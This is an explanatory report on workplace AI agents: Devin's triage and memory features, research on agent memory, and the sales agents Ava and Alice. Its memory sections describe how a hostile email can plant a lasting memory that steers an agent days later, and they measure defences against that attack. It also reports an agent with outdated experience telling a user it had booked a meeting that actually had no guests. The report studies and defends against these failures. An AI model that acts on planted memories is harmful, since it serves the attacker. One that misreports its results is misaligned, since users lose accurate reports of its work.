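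In the launch post, an engineer at Modal, a cloud computing company, says his team wakes up to "really good investigation" without having to prompt Devin. His account carries some weight because he has used the product on real incidents. But Cognition chose the quotation, and it gave no figures for how often the diagnoses were right or how many faults the parent ignored.

Devin Oncall, the successor to Auto-triage, became available to all customers on 19 October 2026, and within ten days Cognition was offering to move existing Auto-triage automations to it. Oncall does similar work in Slack and Microsoft Teams, and also handles incidents from PagerDuty, a service that alerts the engineer on duty. Since 11 November it has had a view that shows whether Devin investigated, forwarded, grouped or skipped each event. The owner can use this view to check skipped messages, which are hard to find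 in the channel because Devin doesn't reply to them.

### What Cognition changed after a dozen sessions

Cognition introduced the parent session because of an early failure, which it describes in *Devin's Slack Etiquette*. In the first version of watched channels, about a dozen related messages came in about one unreliable deployment, and Devin opened a dozen sessions, each investigating in its own thread. Cognition changed the architecture so that every message in a watched channel now goes to a single triage agent with a list of open issues.

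This removed part of the problem, because separate messages no longer automatically start separate investigations. But it doesn't enforce a limit of one session per fault, so the parent can still misjudge a message and start a second child session for the same deployment.

Cognition had trouble getting Devin to keep quiet in Slack threads, where most messages are people talking to each other. In an ordinary session, every message is meant for Devin. In a note attached to each message, the company asked Devin to consider whether the user might be addressing someone else, and to contribute only if needed. The note didn't settle borderline cases, and Cognition says a model trained to answer questions tends to respond in those. For watched channels, Cognition now begins its instruction with "Silence is your default" and tells Devin there is no credit for volume.

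Cognition injects the note alongside each new message without letting copies pile up in the conversation. If the harness kept every copy, a long thread would fill the context with identical warnings.

The harness conflicted with the prompt. It required Devin to report back before going to sleep, so Devin had to post something whether or not it had anything to add. Rewording the prompt could not fix this, so Cognition changed the loop to let a Slack session end without a message.

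The last change replaced a limit that the model was instructed to follow with one that the harness enforces. When a person in the thread writes "stop", "be quiet" or "shut up", the harness treats it as a command and doesn't pass it to the model as part of the conversation. Devin then receives no messages from that thread, and so can't reply to them, until somebody tags it again. Previously, the model had to interpret "stop" itself, and it might have apologised at length or decided that the person was talking to a colleague.

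As Cognition describes it, the enforced mute cuts off the thread's messages, which does not necessarily cancel an investigation already under way. A person who wants Devin to stop changing code should check the session itself. The harness also has to recognise the command. "Could you leave this one to us?" means much the same to a colleague, but the harness may pass it to the model as ordinary conversation. A muted Devin will also miss a later message saying that its diagnosis was wrong, unless the writer tags it.

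On 12 November 2026, Cognition added a setting that lets Devin stay in a thread but respond only when somebody mentions it. Organisations can make this the default, and individuals can choose it themselves. For teams that mostly want Devin to answer when called, the setting looks more dependable than any instruction about when to speak.

Cognition tells Devin that "A wrong or unnecessary reply costs more than any number of skipped messages". Taken literally, this means that missing a hundred real faults is better than posting one useless comment. The exaggeration is sensible in a general chat channel, where nobody relies on Devin to answer. But in a channel where people report outages, missing a report can do far more harm than posting an annoying reply, and the owner should say so in the setup prompt. Cognition reports that people trusted Devin more once it talked less, but it doesn't describe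 how it measured trust, and people would also complain less about mistakes they couldn't see.

### Memory and Dreaming

The scratchpad belongs to an automation, while Memory, a separate feature Cognition added on 9 October 2026, belongs to a person. Cognition says Memory saves a user's preferences, corrections and project lessons as notes that carry over to later sessions. If a developer tells Devin on Monday that she wants short pull request descriptions, it should keep them short on Tuesday without being told again.

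Devin writes the notes, and the user can review the files and turn Memory on or off. Cognition says it doesn't share them with the rest of the organisation. Organisation admins can turn the feature on or off for their organisation, and enterprise admins can force it on or off everywhere. Since 6 November, developers who start sessions through the API have also been able to disable it for a session and any child sessions it starts. This could be useful for a standing role, where one employee's habits might not be a good guide to what the company wants.

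Notes collected this way would soon become repetitive, and some would contradict each other, so each night Devin reviews the user's recent sessions and refines what it has saved. Cognition calls this Dreaming. It edits the notes without changing the model itself. The latest runs appear in the Memory tab. Ten days after the launch, Cognition let users turn off Dreaming while keeping Memory.

Dreaming can tidy up the notes, but each edit could also change their meaning. For example, it might shorten "Don't touch the billing tests until the migration is finished" to "Don't touch the billing tests", which would be wrong once the migration ends. A user who reviews the files could notice the error, but few people are likely to read an agent's notes every day.

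Devin now has several places to keep what it learns, and the same sentence gets very different treatment depending on where it ends up:

| Store | What it holds | How it changes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes between runs | Where the last run stopped and what recurs | Devin edits it | Later runs of the same scheduled job |
| Scratchpad | Handled reports, duplicates and code owners | The parent and its children edit it | One Auto-triage automation |
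| Memory | One person's preferences, corrections and lessons | Devin edits it, with a nightly review | That person's sessions |
| Shared skills | Procedures for the whole organisation | People edit them, or Devin proposes a change for an admin to approve | The organisation's sessions |

A shared skill requires approval, but Devin could write "ignore 401s from billing before 9am" in the scratchpad without it. That note would affect the bug channel in much the same way as a skill containing the same instruction, so a company that reviews its skills but not the scratchpad is reviewing only part of the role description.

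Anthropic offers a similar arrangement to developers who build their own agents on its Managed Agents service. An agent's memory is a set of files that the model, Claude, organises with ordinary command-line tools. Anthropic (2026) says that a process called dreaming "verifies and enriches" this memory between sessions, but checking notes against each other won't reveal an error they all share. *New in Claude Managed Agents* listed memory as a public beta and dreaming as a research preview for which customers had to request access.

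Devin's Memory is personal, whereas a memory store in Managed Agents can serve a whole product. Anthropic's example is Spiral, a writing tool that keeps a publisher's editorial principles and the user's style in memory. Spiral scores each draft against them and returns only drafts that pass. A wrong note in that memory could cause Spiral to reject good drafts.

In its own operations, Anthropic handles lasting instructions more like code. Its *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's automatic build and release systems fail. The agent's routing instructions, policies and log of lessons are text files in a GitHub repository, and several colleagues can edit them. The repository keeps earlier versions, so if the agent starts tagging the wrong person, the team can find and reverse the change that caused it. This takes more work than correcting Devin in a thread,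 but it seems worthwhile for a rule that will apply to months of alerts.

### What an automation can spend

Devin can incur charges without a person starting the work. Cognition measures enterprise usage in Agent Compute Units (ACUs), which mostly reflect the number and complexity of Devin's actions and are priced according to the customer's contract. The owner of an automation can set an ACU limit, which stops a session once it has used a given amount, and an invocation limit, which restricts how often the automation can run in a given period.

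Together these put a ceiling on the cost. If an automation can start *N* sessions an hour, each session can use *L* units, and a unit costs *p*, then the sessions started in one hour can cost at most

*C* = *N* × *L* × *p*.

Cognition gives ten invocations an hour as an example of a limit. If each session were limited to 5 ACUs at $2 per ACU (both figures are invented), the sessions started in one hour could cost at most 10 × 5 × $2 = $100. A trigger stuck at the maximum for a 48-hour weekend could cost $4,800 before anybody returned to work. An hour's bill may exceed $100 if earlier sessions are still running, but the weekend total can't exceed $4,800.

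Child sessions can raise the maximum cost. According to Cognition, each child session in Auto-triage counts as a session against the ACU budget. If each of the ten sessions started three children, each with its own 5-ACU limit, there would be 40 sessions in the hour, costing up to $400. Anyone setting a limit for Auto-triage therefore needs to estimate how many child sessions a busy hour might produce.

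Both caps are optional, and according to the September 2026 guide, an automation with neither runs without limits. *N* is then the number of outside events that trigger it, and *L* is the amount of work Devin finds to do. Cognition suggests limits in most of its templates and recommends keeping them until the owner trusts the automation, but an owner who builds one from scratch has to come up with any limits themselves.

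The invocation cap also ignores how important each event is, and a larger budget wouldn't fix this. If Cognition's first version had been limited to ten sessions an hour, a dozen messages about the unreliable deployment would have used all ten, and a report of failed payments later that hour would not have started a session. The activity tab lists skipped invocations, but someone has to check the tab to see them.

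Wider limits also apply. In November 2026 Cognition was testing monthly budgets for enterprise customers. When a budget runs out, Devin can't start new sessions for the organisations it covers, and running ones go to sleep. This stops a runaway automation, but it also stops everyone else's sessions. On the self-serve plans, automations stop when the customer runs out of credits. Customers can turn on automatic top-ups to avoid interruptions, but this weakens the only cap they have by default.

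### Who notices an outdated schedule

Since 9 October 2026, Cognition has sent notices after a schedule's first, third and ninth failures in a row, with longer gaps as the failures continue. This prevents an hourly job from generating too many emails, but it means that notices for a weekly job arrive in weeks one, three and nine. If the interval keeps tripling, the next will come in week 27, about half a year after the first failure.

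A scheduled task that still runs successfully but is no longer useful is harder to catch. Suppose the company moves its feature flags to a new system and forgets about the Monday clean-up. Devin checks the old system every week, finds nothing to remove and finishes successfully, so there is no failure to report. A human employee would probably ask after a few weeks whether anyone still needed this done. Devin might too, if its notes showed a long run of empty results and its instructions encouraged it to ask, but Cognition has not described any check that would make it do so.

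Older schedules are especially easy to forget. Cognition now treats its original scheduled sessions as a legacy feature and creates new ones as automations, but the old ones keep running. According to Cognition's November 2026 documentation, they no longer have a sidebar entry, so their owner must open a particular settings page to see them. By default, they send email only when they fail. They also run as the last person who edited them, so if a colleague corrects a typo in the prompt, the job then runs under that colleague's identity.

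On 16 November Cognition replaced the Archive button with "Mark done", which moves a session out of one person's sidebar while it continues to run for its other subscribers. This is useful when somebody else still needs the work, but if every subscriber marks the session as done, it can presumably keep running with nobody watching.

Cognition lets owners check whether an automation is still active. Each automation has a history of its runs, with links to the sessions, and the list of automations shows a small graph of the past 30 days. But these records don't show whether anybody still wants the automation. Only a person who knows why the company set it up can answer that, and that person may have changed jobs.

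The simplest remedy is to name an owner and a review date when creating the automation. Cognition's one-time trigger could help by starting a session in three months to ask the owner whether the Monday job should continue. Companies can also define their automations in text files through Terraform, a tool for managing software settings, which lets them review the whole list and see who changed what. An expiry date is better for work with a known end, such as monitoring a migration. The iCalendar format behind Cognition's schedules has an UNTIL field for this, and an owner who uses it should test that Devin stops on that date.

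## Two experiments on agents that remember across days

Since Cognition has not measured how much Devin's notes help, the better evidence on memory comes from research systems. In February 2026, a team at Microsoft described simulated office workers designed to keep plans and notes from one day to the next. In July, three researchers at New Mexico State University tested how easily an outsider could corrupt the memory of an email and calendar assistant.

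### A simulated working day

Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *CORPGEN*, call their agents digital employees. Each has a fixed identity, which covers its role, its objectives and its daily routine, and it operates Microsoft Office through the windows and menus that a person would use. It works from 8:00 to 18:00 by default, with up to ten minutes' random variation for realism. The day runs as follows:

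1. If the agent has no plan for the month, it writes one with objectives and dates. A researcher's plan might call for findings by week two, a draft by week three and a presentation at the end of the month.
2. The agent turns the monthly plan into 6 to 12 tasks for the day, ranks them and saves the list.
3. The harness retrieves a few notes from memory. It favours recent notes, notes marked as important (such as a failure or a change of plan) and notes that resemble the current work.
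4. The harness narrows the list of tools to those that suit the current goals. The agent then alternates between reasoning and acting.
5. The agent saves a summary of what it did, and the harness returns to step 3. At least five minutes must pass between the start of one cycle and the next.
6. When working hours end, the agent writes a reflection on the day and adds what it learned to long-term memory.

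After three failed attempts at a task, the agent skips it and the system logs the failure. The published loop has no step for asking a person for help, so it lacks the escalation rule that a real job would need.

For each task the agent completes, CORPGEN also saves a short demonstration of what the agent did, filed under the application it used. When a similar task comes up in that application, the harness shows the model the demonstration as an example. The researchers call this experiential learning, although the model itself doesn't change.

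### Completion rates under load

The researchers combined 46 office tasks from OSWorld, an existing benchmark, into one session of up to six hours. They tested three computer-operating agents, both alone and inside CORPGEN: Microsoft's UFO2, OpenAI's computer-use-preview, and a version of the OpenAI agent with an added planning hierarchy. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | About 12 tasks | About 23 | About 35 | 46 |
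|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 alone | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| UFO2 in CORPGEN | 8.3 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI agent alone | 16.7 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI agent in CORPGEN | 16.7 | 13.0 | 14.3 | 16.3 |
| Hierarchical version alone | 25.0 | 17.4 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| Hierarchical version in CORPGEN | 25.0 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 17.4 |

Without CORPGEN, all three agents did worse as the load grew. One explanation the researchers offer is that agents mix up details from different tasks, so that an agent told to update "the Q4 spreadsheet" picks the wrong one. At the full load, all three did better with CORPGEN. The hierarchical version's completion rate still fell from 25.0% to 17.4%, contrary to the claim in Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* that rates held steady or rose under CORPGEN. Every system finished fewer than a fifth of the 46 tasks. The experiments used GPT-5.1,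 a model from November 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to what current models can complete.

Microsoft's headline figure, a 3.5-fold improvement from 4.3% to 15.2%, comes from a separate test in which each session held tasks from one category, such as Word or Excel. Those percentages mean that UFO2 completed two of the 46 tasks on its own and seven inside CORPGEN.

In that test the researchers added CORPGEN's parts in stages. Planning and context management raised the number of completed tasks from two to four, and extra tools for planning and tracking left it at four. The library of past successes, added together with automatic feedback on the agent's work, raised it to seven. The library seems to have made the most difference, but the evidence is a gain of only three tasks. When Jaye and colleagues ran what looks like the same comparison again for another table, UFO2 completed five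 tasks on its own and seven inside CORPGEN. UFO2 had completed only two on its own the first time, which suggests that chance played a large part.

### What the simulated office leaves out

CORPGEN can run for many simulated days, but every reported experiment lasted one. Microsoft says it has yet to test memory across several workdays. The results therefore support reusing a successful method within a day, but don't show whether an agent's evening reflection helps it the next morning.

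The office also has no customers and no manager who changes her mind partway through the day. A wrong edit to a spreadsheet harms nobody, and nobody sent the agents hostile email. The researchers acknowledge that they had no data on how real companies behave, and they left the study of several digital employees working together for later.

*ClawMark* (2026) comes closer to a continuing job. Each of its 100 tasks lasts two to six simulated workdays, and the office changes overnight. In one task, an agent handles an insurance claim for a fire while new evidence arrives and somebody overwrites a table of rates without telling the agent. The best of seven agents completed only 20.0% of the tasks in full, although the top score for partial progress was 75.8 out of 100. On the three-day tasks, six of the seven agents did worse on the second day, after the first outside changes. An agent that relied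 on the previous day's notes would do badly here, but the second day's work may also have been harder in other ways.

### A message that outlasts its session

If an agent has no memory, a hostile email can affect only the session in which the agent reads it. An agent with memory might read the email on Monday and save its content as a note. When the user asks for something ordinary on Thursday, the harness retrieves the note because it seems relevant. The agent doesn't see the email in that session, so it has little reason to doubt what looks like its own knowledge. Monday's log may show nothing wrong, and deleting the email doesn't delete the note.

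In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested this on five published memory designs: A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS. They adapted each to work as an email and calendar assistant, ran it with four language models, and gave it a simulated week of 32 messages and invitations to remember. They then tried 16 attacks, five times each. The attacker could send a message but had no access to the user's account, the agent or its memory. The attacker's aims included making the agent give wrong answers, leak private information or exceed its role.

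The agents stored the hostile content in about 98% of trials. The average activation rate, which measures how often a planted memory changed what the agent later did, was about 60%. The agents were research designs with simulated tools, so these figures aren't estimates for any product on sale. Devin's scratchpad, for example, was not tested.

The results depended on the type of memory. ExpeL stores examples of successful actions rather than facts, and it had the lowest activation rates, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. The researchers think this is because it treats a memory as a precedent, not an established fact. Yet ExpeL followed ordinary prompt injections, which try to take effect at once, in 92% of trials, while most of the other designs almost never did. Buyers therefore can't assume that an agent that resists one attack will resist the other.

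Filters built for prompt injection may not help either. One the researchers tried caught none of their messages. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that a planted memory can look just like a valid fact or company policy and need not contain a command.

### Experience that goes out of date

An agent's memory can also mislead it when nobody is attacking. CORPGEN's library helped because the agent could copy what had worked before. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent does this after its tools have changed. In one case, a calendar service renamed its participants field from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used the service before kept writing "attendees". The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and created a meeting with nobody invited, and the agent reported success to the user.

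In the hardest version of the test, the documentation gave the range of a value, such as a priority from 1 to 4, but not its meaning. Agents new to the task succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with valid experience succeeded every time, but those whose experience came from before a change succeeded only 23% of the time. If a share *p* of tasks follows such a change, an experienced agent succeeds at a rate of 1 − 0.77*p*, so memory improves the average success rate as long as *p* is below about 0.48. With complete documentation, newcomers succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, so memory could add little, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%.

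The problem appeared in conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes and reusable skills, so moving a procedure from a notebook into a skill doesn't solve it.

Coding agents have a similar difficulty. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested five memory systems on 76 programming tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. It found 115 failures in which a memory visibly shaped the wrong decision, though this count isn't a failure rate. In these failures, the agent typically applied a remembered fix without checking that it suited the task.

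Mistakes can also spread through the store, so deleting the original record may come too late to contain them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent retrieves a flawed record, copies its error and saves the result as a new record. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adds that a faulty general lesson can affect the work from which the agent draws its next lesson.

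In *StateWise* (2026), researchers corrupted one of an agent's memory records and left everything else unchanged. The agent completed fewer tasks and took unsafe actions. Deleting the record made the agent safer but did little to restore its performance, because it had needed the correct information. Someone therefore has to find the bad record and correct it.

### Checking what the agent saves

Torres and colleagues also tested a defence with two checkpoints. A language model judges each memory before the agent saves it, and an optional second check screens memories when the harness retrieves them. The strictness of the first check can vary. In the middle setting, the model gives each candidate four scores between 0 and 1, for future usefulness (*u*), reliability (*r*), origin (*o*) and type (*t*). Ordinary code then calculates

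*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r* and *V* = *t*(1 − *o*),

and saves the memory only if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1. If it comes from an untrusted sender, with an origin score of 0.2, *V* is 0.8 and the code rejects it. The same instruction from the user has an origin score of 1, so *V* is 0.

The scores still depend on a model's judgment, and this setting admitted at least 70% of the hostile memories with the GPT and Gemini models. The strictest setting, which uses a seven-point checklist and a second judge, admitted an average of 15% with three of the four models but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the retrieval check reduced successful attacks to under 12% with the three models and 20% with Llama.

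The stricter settings made most combinations only slightly less useful. With A-Mem, the main design reported, they typically lowered a score for matching the correct answer by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was larger for ExpeL and for agents running on Llama. Torres and colleagues caution that they chose the weights by intuition and that their attacker didn't know about the defence.

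In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four such defences on ordinary conversations that contained no attacks. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Running all four together used 4.5% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). But the defence that screened memories at retrieval withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, which a buyer who looked only at accuracy would not notice. A blind audit found good grounds for only 2 of 50 sampled removals.

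### Recording where a memory came from

Recording the source of each memory is an obvious remedy, but the harness also has to use the record sensibly. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, a memory product from the author's own company. When false statements made up 1.2% of the store, the accuracy of answers fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that examined the text of each entry stopped none of the 360 false statements, because a false statement looks like a true one to anybody who doesn't already know the answer.

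Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum, mainly of similarity to the question (weight *wₛ*) and trust in the source (weight *wₜ*). Internal sources have a trust score of 0.7, and untrusted sources have a score of 0. Other things being equal, a false entry from an untrusted source outranks a true internal one if its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7*wₜ*/*wₛ*. With the default weights, *wₛ* = 0.60 and *wₜ* = 0.15, that threshold is 0.175. The false entries scored 0.32 higher on similarity, so the defence had almost no effect.

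Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 moved the limit to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then removed the attack and labelled the entries containing the true answers as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the ranking excluded those entries completely. This would be a serious problem for a support agent, since much of what it needs to know comes from customers. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved memories that can come from untrusted sources, but hasn't built or tested this.

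When an agent condenses a long conversation into a short note, the note may keep an outsider's claim but drop the fact that an outsider made it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the platform keep a record of the source and check it before risky actions. The agent can still use the claim as information, but not as authorisation. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) would let a memory authorise an action only if two independent trusted sources support it, such as an internal register and a bank's confirmation, or if the user gives fresh approval.

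A buyer can also limit what the agent may save, which *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* calls the simplest first line of defence. In the bug channel, the agent might save code owners and known duplicates, accept changes of owner only from employees, and never save instructions from a fault report. Bhowmik's test doesn't measure the downsides of such a rule. It included a check to block messages from anyone but the user, but the check blocked nothing because every message counted as the user's.

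Source records wouldn't have revealed the renamed calendar field, because the agent's outdated knowledge came from its own successful work. Xu and colleagues found that announcing the update barely helped, but telling the agent to read back what it had saved in the calendar and correct any mismatch raised success from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation and from 46% to 91% with complete documentation. The agent then needed 10.6 and 6.5 calls to the model per task, respectively, compared with about 3 for an agent with valid experience. That is a lot of extra calls to make on every task, but the check is probably worthwhile for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an invoice.

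## Ava and Alice: AI sales development representatives

Artisan's Ava and 11x's Alice do the work of a sales development representative (SDR), although Artisan prefers the near-synonym "business development representative". They can send thousands of sales emails a month to strangers, and nobody can take back an email once it has been delivered.

A human SDR starts from a description of the companies most likely to buy and looks for people there who could approve or influence a purchase. The SDR reads up on each person, writes or calls, and follows up several times, because most people ignore a first message. If somebody shows interest, the SDR answers simple questions and books a meeting with an account executive, the colleague who does the selling. Mistakes mostly affect people outside the company, such as a stranger who gets a fifth unwanted email or a customer who gets a pitch for a product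 she already pays for.

Buyers of an AI sales development representative make most of their decisions before it writes to anyone. 11x tells them in its *Alice overview* that "you configure the inputs, not each message".

### Choosing whom to contact

In late 2026, Alice's set-up included an "ideal customer profile". According to 11x's *ICP and targeting*, an admin filters companies by industry, size, revenue, location and technology, and filters people by job title, seniority and function. Alice then looks for matches in a database that 11x says holds more than 400 million business contacts.

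The admin also lists who Alice must not contact. 11x recommends excluding at least existing customers, companies with a deal in progress, competitors, partners and anyone who has opted out. Alice reads some of this from the customer relationship management system (CRM), the database where a company records its customers, its deals and the salesperson responsible for each account. If ordinary code applies the exclusions, they are enforced limits, but they still depend on accurate records. If a salesperson forgets to enter a new deal, Alice may write to a company that is about to sign. 11x advises admins to check account ownership before launch.

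A component called the Qualification Agent then compares each remaining prospect with the profile. 11x tells admins to read through the rejections because nobody reports a good prospect that the agent wrongly rejected. Someone it wrongly accepts gets an irrelevant email and may complain.

Ava has similar controls. According to Artisan's guide to campaign settings, users can upload lists of people and companies to exclude, skip anyone another campaign has recently contacted, and limit how many people Ava contacts at one company. By default, Ava also excludes everyone on the organisation's do-not-contact list, but users can turn this off for a campaign, and Artisan describes no approval step. A salesperson under pressure to find more leads could therefore have Ava contact people the company has promised not to contact.

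### Whose name is on the email

Ava writes in the name of the customer's staff. Each "sender" is a person whose mailboxes, calendar link, signature and professional background Ava can use. An ordered list of rules determines which sender gets each prospect. For example, the first rule might assign a prospect to the salesperson who already owns the contact in the CRM. The last rule, which users can't remove, assigns the remaining prospects to senders in turn.

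A salesperson is therefore answerable for messages they may never have read. 11x's *Set up Alice* suggests a sensible test, which is to ask whether you would be comfortable with a salesperson sending each sample draft under their own name.

Both agents write from material the customer supplies, such as product details and case studies. Alice's knowledge base also includes instructed limits called "boundaries", which are claims Alice must never make and topics it must pass to a person. 11x compares writing all this to briefing a new SDR in their first week.

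Alice also researches each prospect on the web and social media, so a prompt injection could come from an online profile as well as a reply. This is a good reason to keep confidential prices and customer details out of the knowledge base.

### Approval and daily limits

Ava has an enforced escalation rule for outgoing messages. If the user turns on "Require approval before sending", each draft waits until a person approves it. The reviewer can also have Ava rewrite a draft, with or without instructions. An approved message still waits for a free slot in the sending schedule.

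When the review setting is off, Ava schedules and sends messages without approval. Users can still check the scheduled messages and cancel any of them, according to Artisan's *After you launch a campaign*. The difference matters most when users are too busy to read drafts, because automatic mode sends unread messages that review mode would hold.

An older Artisan help page recommended that customers approve emails by hand at first, which meant visiting the platform every day. Most customers seem to stop doing this or never start. In a comparison with 11x, Artisan says more than 90% of its customers run Ava fully autonomously. The figure comes from the company's own sales pitch, but it suggests that the approval setting protects few of the people who receive Ava's emails.

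For Alice, 11x recommends that an admin read the drafts for a sample of prospects, launch at low volume and check the results daily for the first week. Reading a sample is a good way to find faults that appear in every message, such as an outdated price, but a much worse way to find rare ones. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, a random sample of 30 has about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of containing none. At that rate, the first emails to 2,000 prospects would include about 20 with such an error.

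Ava's daily limit is also enforced, but it counts only new prospects. If the limit is 50 and each person gets five messages over several weeks, Ava could eventually send 250 emails a day. Users can also have Ava "recycle" people who never answered, which puts them through the sequence again after a set interval. Users choose how many times Ava can do this.

### When a prospect replies

According to 11x's *Smart replies*, Alice sorts each reply into a category, such as a request for information ("Send me pricing") or an objection ("We already use X"). For each category, the admin decides whether Alice answers, does nothing or passes the conversation to a person.

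Software can enforce that choice only after a model has categorized the message. Suppose an admin lets Alice answer requests for information but wants a person to handle objections. If a prospect writes "We already use a competitor, but what do you charge?", the message fits both categories, and the one the model picks determines whether a person sees it before a reply goes out.

11x also suggests making some topics "unconditional escalations", including contract terms, security details, delivery promises and anything from an existing customer. Code could recognise an existing customer by looking up the sender in the CRM, but the other rules depend on the model's judgement. 11x says the most important test is to ask Alice something its knowledge base doesn't cover and confirm that it escalates. The company also warns against sending escalations to a channel nobody watches, because the conversation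 then looks as if somebody is handling it.

11x is less cautious when marketing the same feature. On its *Smart Replies* product page, it promises that "Nothing sits in an inbox waiting for a human", although an escalated reply has to wait for one.

Ava's equivalent is "Autopilot replies", which is set separately from approval of outgoing messages. When it is on, Ava can answer questions, send a link or book a meeting. The user can write instructions about when to bring in a person, but this escalation rule is only an instructed limit. When Autopilot is off, Artisan can forward the first positive or neutral reply in a conversation to the sender's main mailbox. This forwarding doesn't work when Autopilot is on, so senders who want to know what Ava is saying in their name have to use Slack notifications or check the platform.

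### One prospect, from list to meeting

This example uses Ava's settings and invented people. Daniel is a salesperson at a company that sells software for planning staff shifts, and Elena runs operations for a hotel group.

| Stage | What Ava does | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Finds Elena in the target audience and checks the exclusions | Add her or her employer to an exclusion list |
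| Choice of sender | Finds no owner for her in the CRM, so assigns her to Daniel in turn | Change the senders or the order of the rules |
| First email | Drafts a message in Daniel's name | Approve it or ask for a new draft in review mode, or cancel it in automatic mode |
| Follow-up | Drafts another message when Elena doesn't answer | The same choices again |
| Reply | Answers Elena's question about payroll systems if Autopilot is on | Leave Autopilot off and answer her personally |
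| Qualification | Checks whether she has enough staff to need the product | Set up to five conditions in advance |
| Booking | Puts a meeting in Daniel's calendar | Change whose calendar receives meetings, or cancel the meeting |

In review mode with Autopilot off, a person sees every message before Elena gets it. With the opposite settings, she could exchange several messages with the agent writing as Daniel before Daniel himself has heard of her. People can still intervene at all the same points, but they don't have to.

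The admin can intervene with Alice mainly through the profile, the sample of drafts and the handling of each reply category. The admin also decides what removes a prospect from the sequence. 11x suggests any reply, a booked meeting, a bounced email or a new deal with the same company. If replies didn't stop the sequence, Elena could ask her question and then receive an automatic email asking why she hadn't answered.

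### Mailbox providers and LinkedIn

Email providers can stop a sales agent regardless of what its owner wants. They look at how much an address sends, how many recipients complain, and whether the sender has published three records (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) that help prove where a message came from. 11x warns that providers treat a sudden burst of email from an unknown domain as a sign of spam. New mailboxes therefore need a "warm-up", in which the volume rises gradually. Google has long capped paid Workspace accounts at 2,000 messages a day, but cold emails would probably start landing in spam folders before an account reached that limit.

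Vendors can spread outgoing email across several mailboxes. Artisan prompts customers to get more mailboxes if they have too few for their daily target, and 11x rotates between the mailboxes it manages. Both support sending from a separate domain, which protects the reputation of the company's ordinary email but also means that complaints from strangers do the company less harm.

*LinkedIn's B2B Data Crackdown*, a blog post by LeadGenius, which sells business data, notes that LinkedIn's user agreement bans bots, browser plug-ins and other tools that copy its data. The agreement has also long banned unauthorised automated messages. 11x still recommends LinkedIn for reaching senior people, so a buyer should ask how Alice sends those messages and whose account LinkedIn would suspend if they broke its rules.

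LinkedIn removed Artisan's company presence from its site in December 2025, and users guessed that Ava had been spamming people. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Perché LinkedIn aveva buttato fuori dalla sua rete la startup Artisan* reports a different explanation, which Artisan's chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, gave to TechCrunch. He said LinkedIn had emailed on 19 December to object to Artisan's use of its name on the Artisan website, and to say that some of Artisan's data suppliers might have scraped LinkedIn without permission. Artisan removed the references and checked its suppliers, and LinkedIn restored its presence after about two weeks. This is only Artisan's account, but if it is right, no setting in Ava would have prevented the ban, because the problem was where the contacts came from.

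LinkedIn has since tightened access further. Users can no longer download their connections' email addresses or current employers, according to *LinkedIn implements restrictions on personal data access* (Hutchinson, 30 November 2026). Previously, salespeople could have exported their own contacts and uploaded them to an agent.

### Email, calls and disclosure under the law

The American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows companies to email strangers without consent, including at their work addresses. Emails must have honest subject lines and sender details, a postal address and a working way to opt out, and the sender must honour an opt-out within ten business days. The company whose product the email promotes remains responsible even if a vendor sends it. But Ava's users can choose whether to add an unsubscribe line, and Artisan says only that the line can help meet legal requirements "in certain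 regions".

People also opt out in ordinary replies, such as "please stop writing to me". An agent has to recognise these replies and record the opt-out permanently. If it only ends the current sequence, another campaign could contact the same person a month later.

Phone calls face stricter rules. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so calls that use one to reach mobile phones generally need prior consent. 11x says that Alice calls people only where the required consent exists, but in its set-up guide it tells admins to enable calling only where they have that consent. The software presumably relies on the customer's records of who has consented. According to Artisan's settings guide, Ava writes talking points and a person makes the call, so the artificial-voice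 rule doesn't apply.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Elena sees Daniel's name, signature and calendar link, so it isn't obvious to her. Lawyers might dispute whether a single cold email counts as direct interaction, but an automated conversation about payroll systems seems clearly to count. Artisan's guide to campaign settings includes an unsubscribe line but no AI notice, so a buyer with European prospects should ask how Artisan meets this duty.

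### Advertising and the record

Artisan became known for billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop hiring humans". Carmichael-Jack has said that the company chose the slogan to attract attention. He joked that he wished he had also planned the LinkedIn ban, which brought Artisan more enquiries every day. Despite the slogan, Ava is set up to work with human senders, human callers and somebody to take the meetings.

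In 2025, TechCrunch reported that 11x's website displayed the logos of companies that weren't customers. One of them, the sales-data company ZoomInfo, said it had never given 11x permission to use its logo. TechCrunch also reported that many customers had signed one-year contracts that let them leave after three months, and that 11x kept counting the full year's revenue after some had left. The article quoted a claim that 11x had been losing 70% to 80% of its customers.

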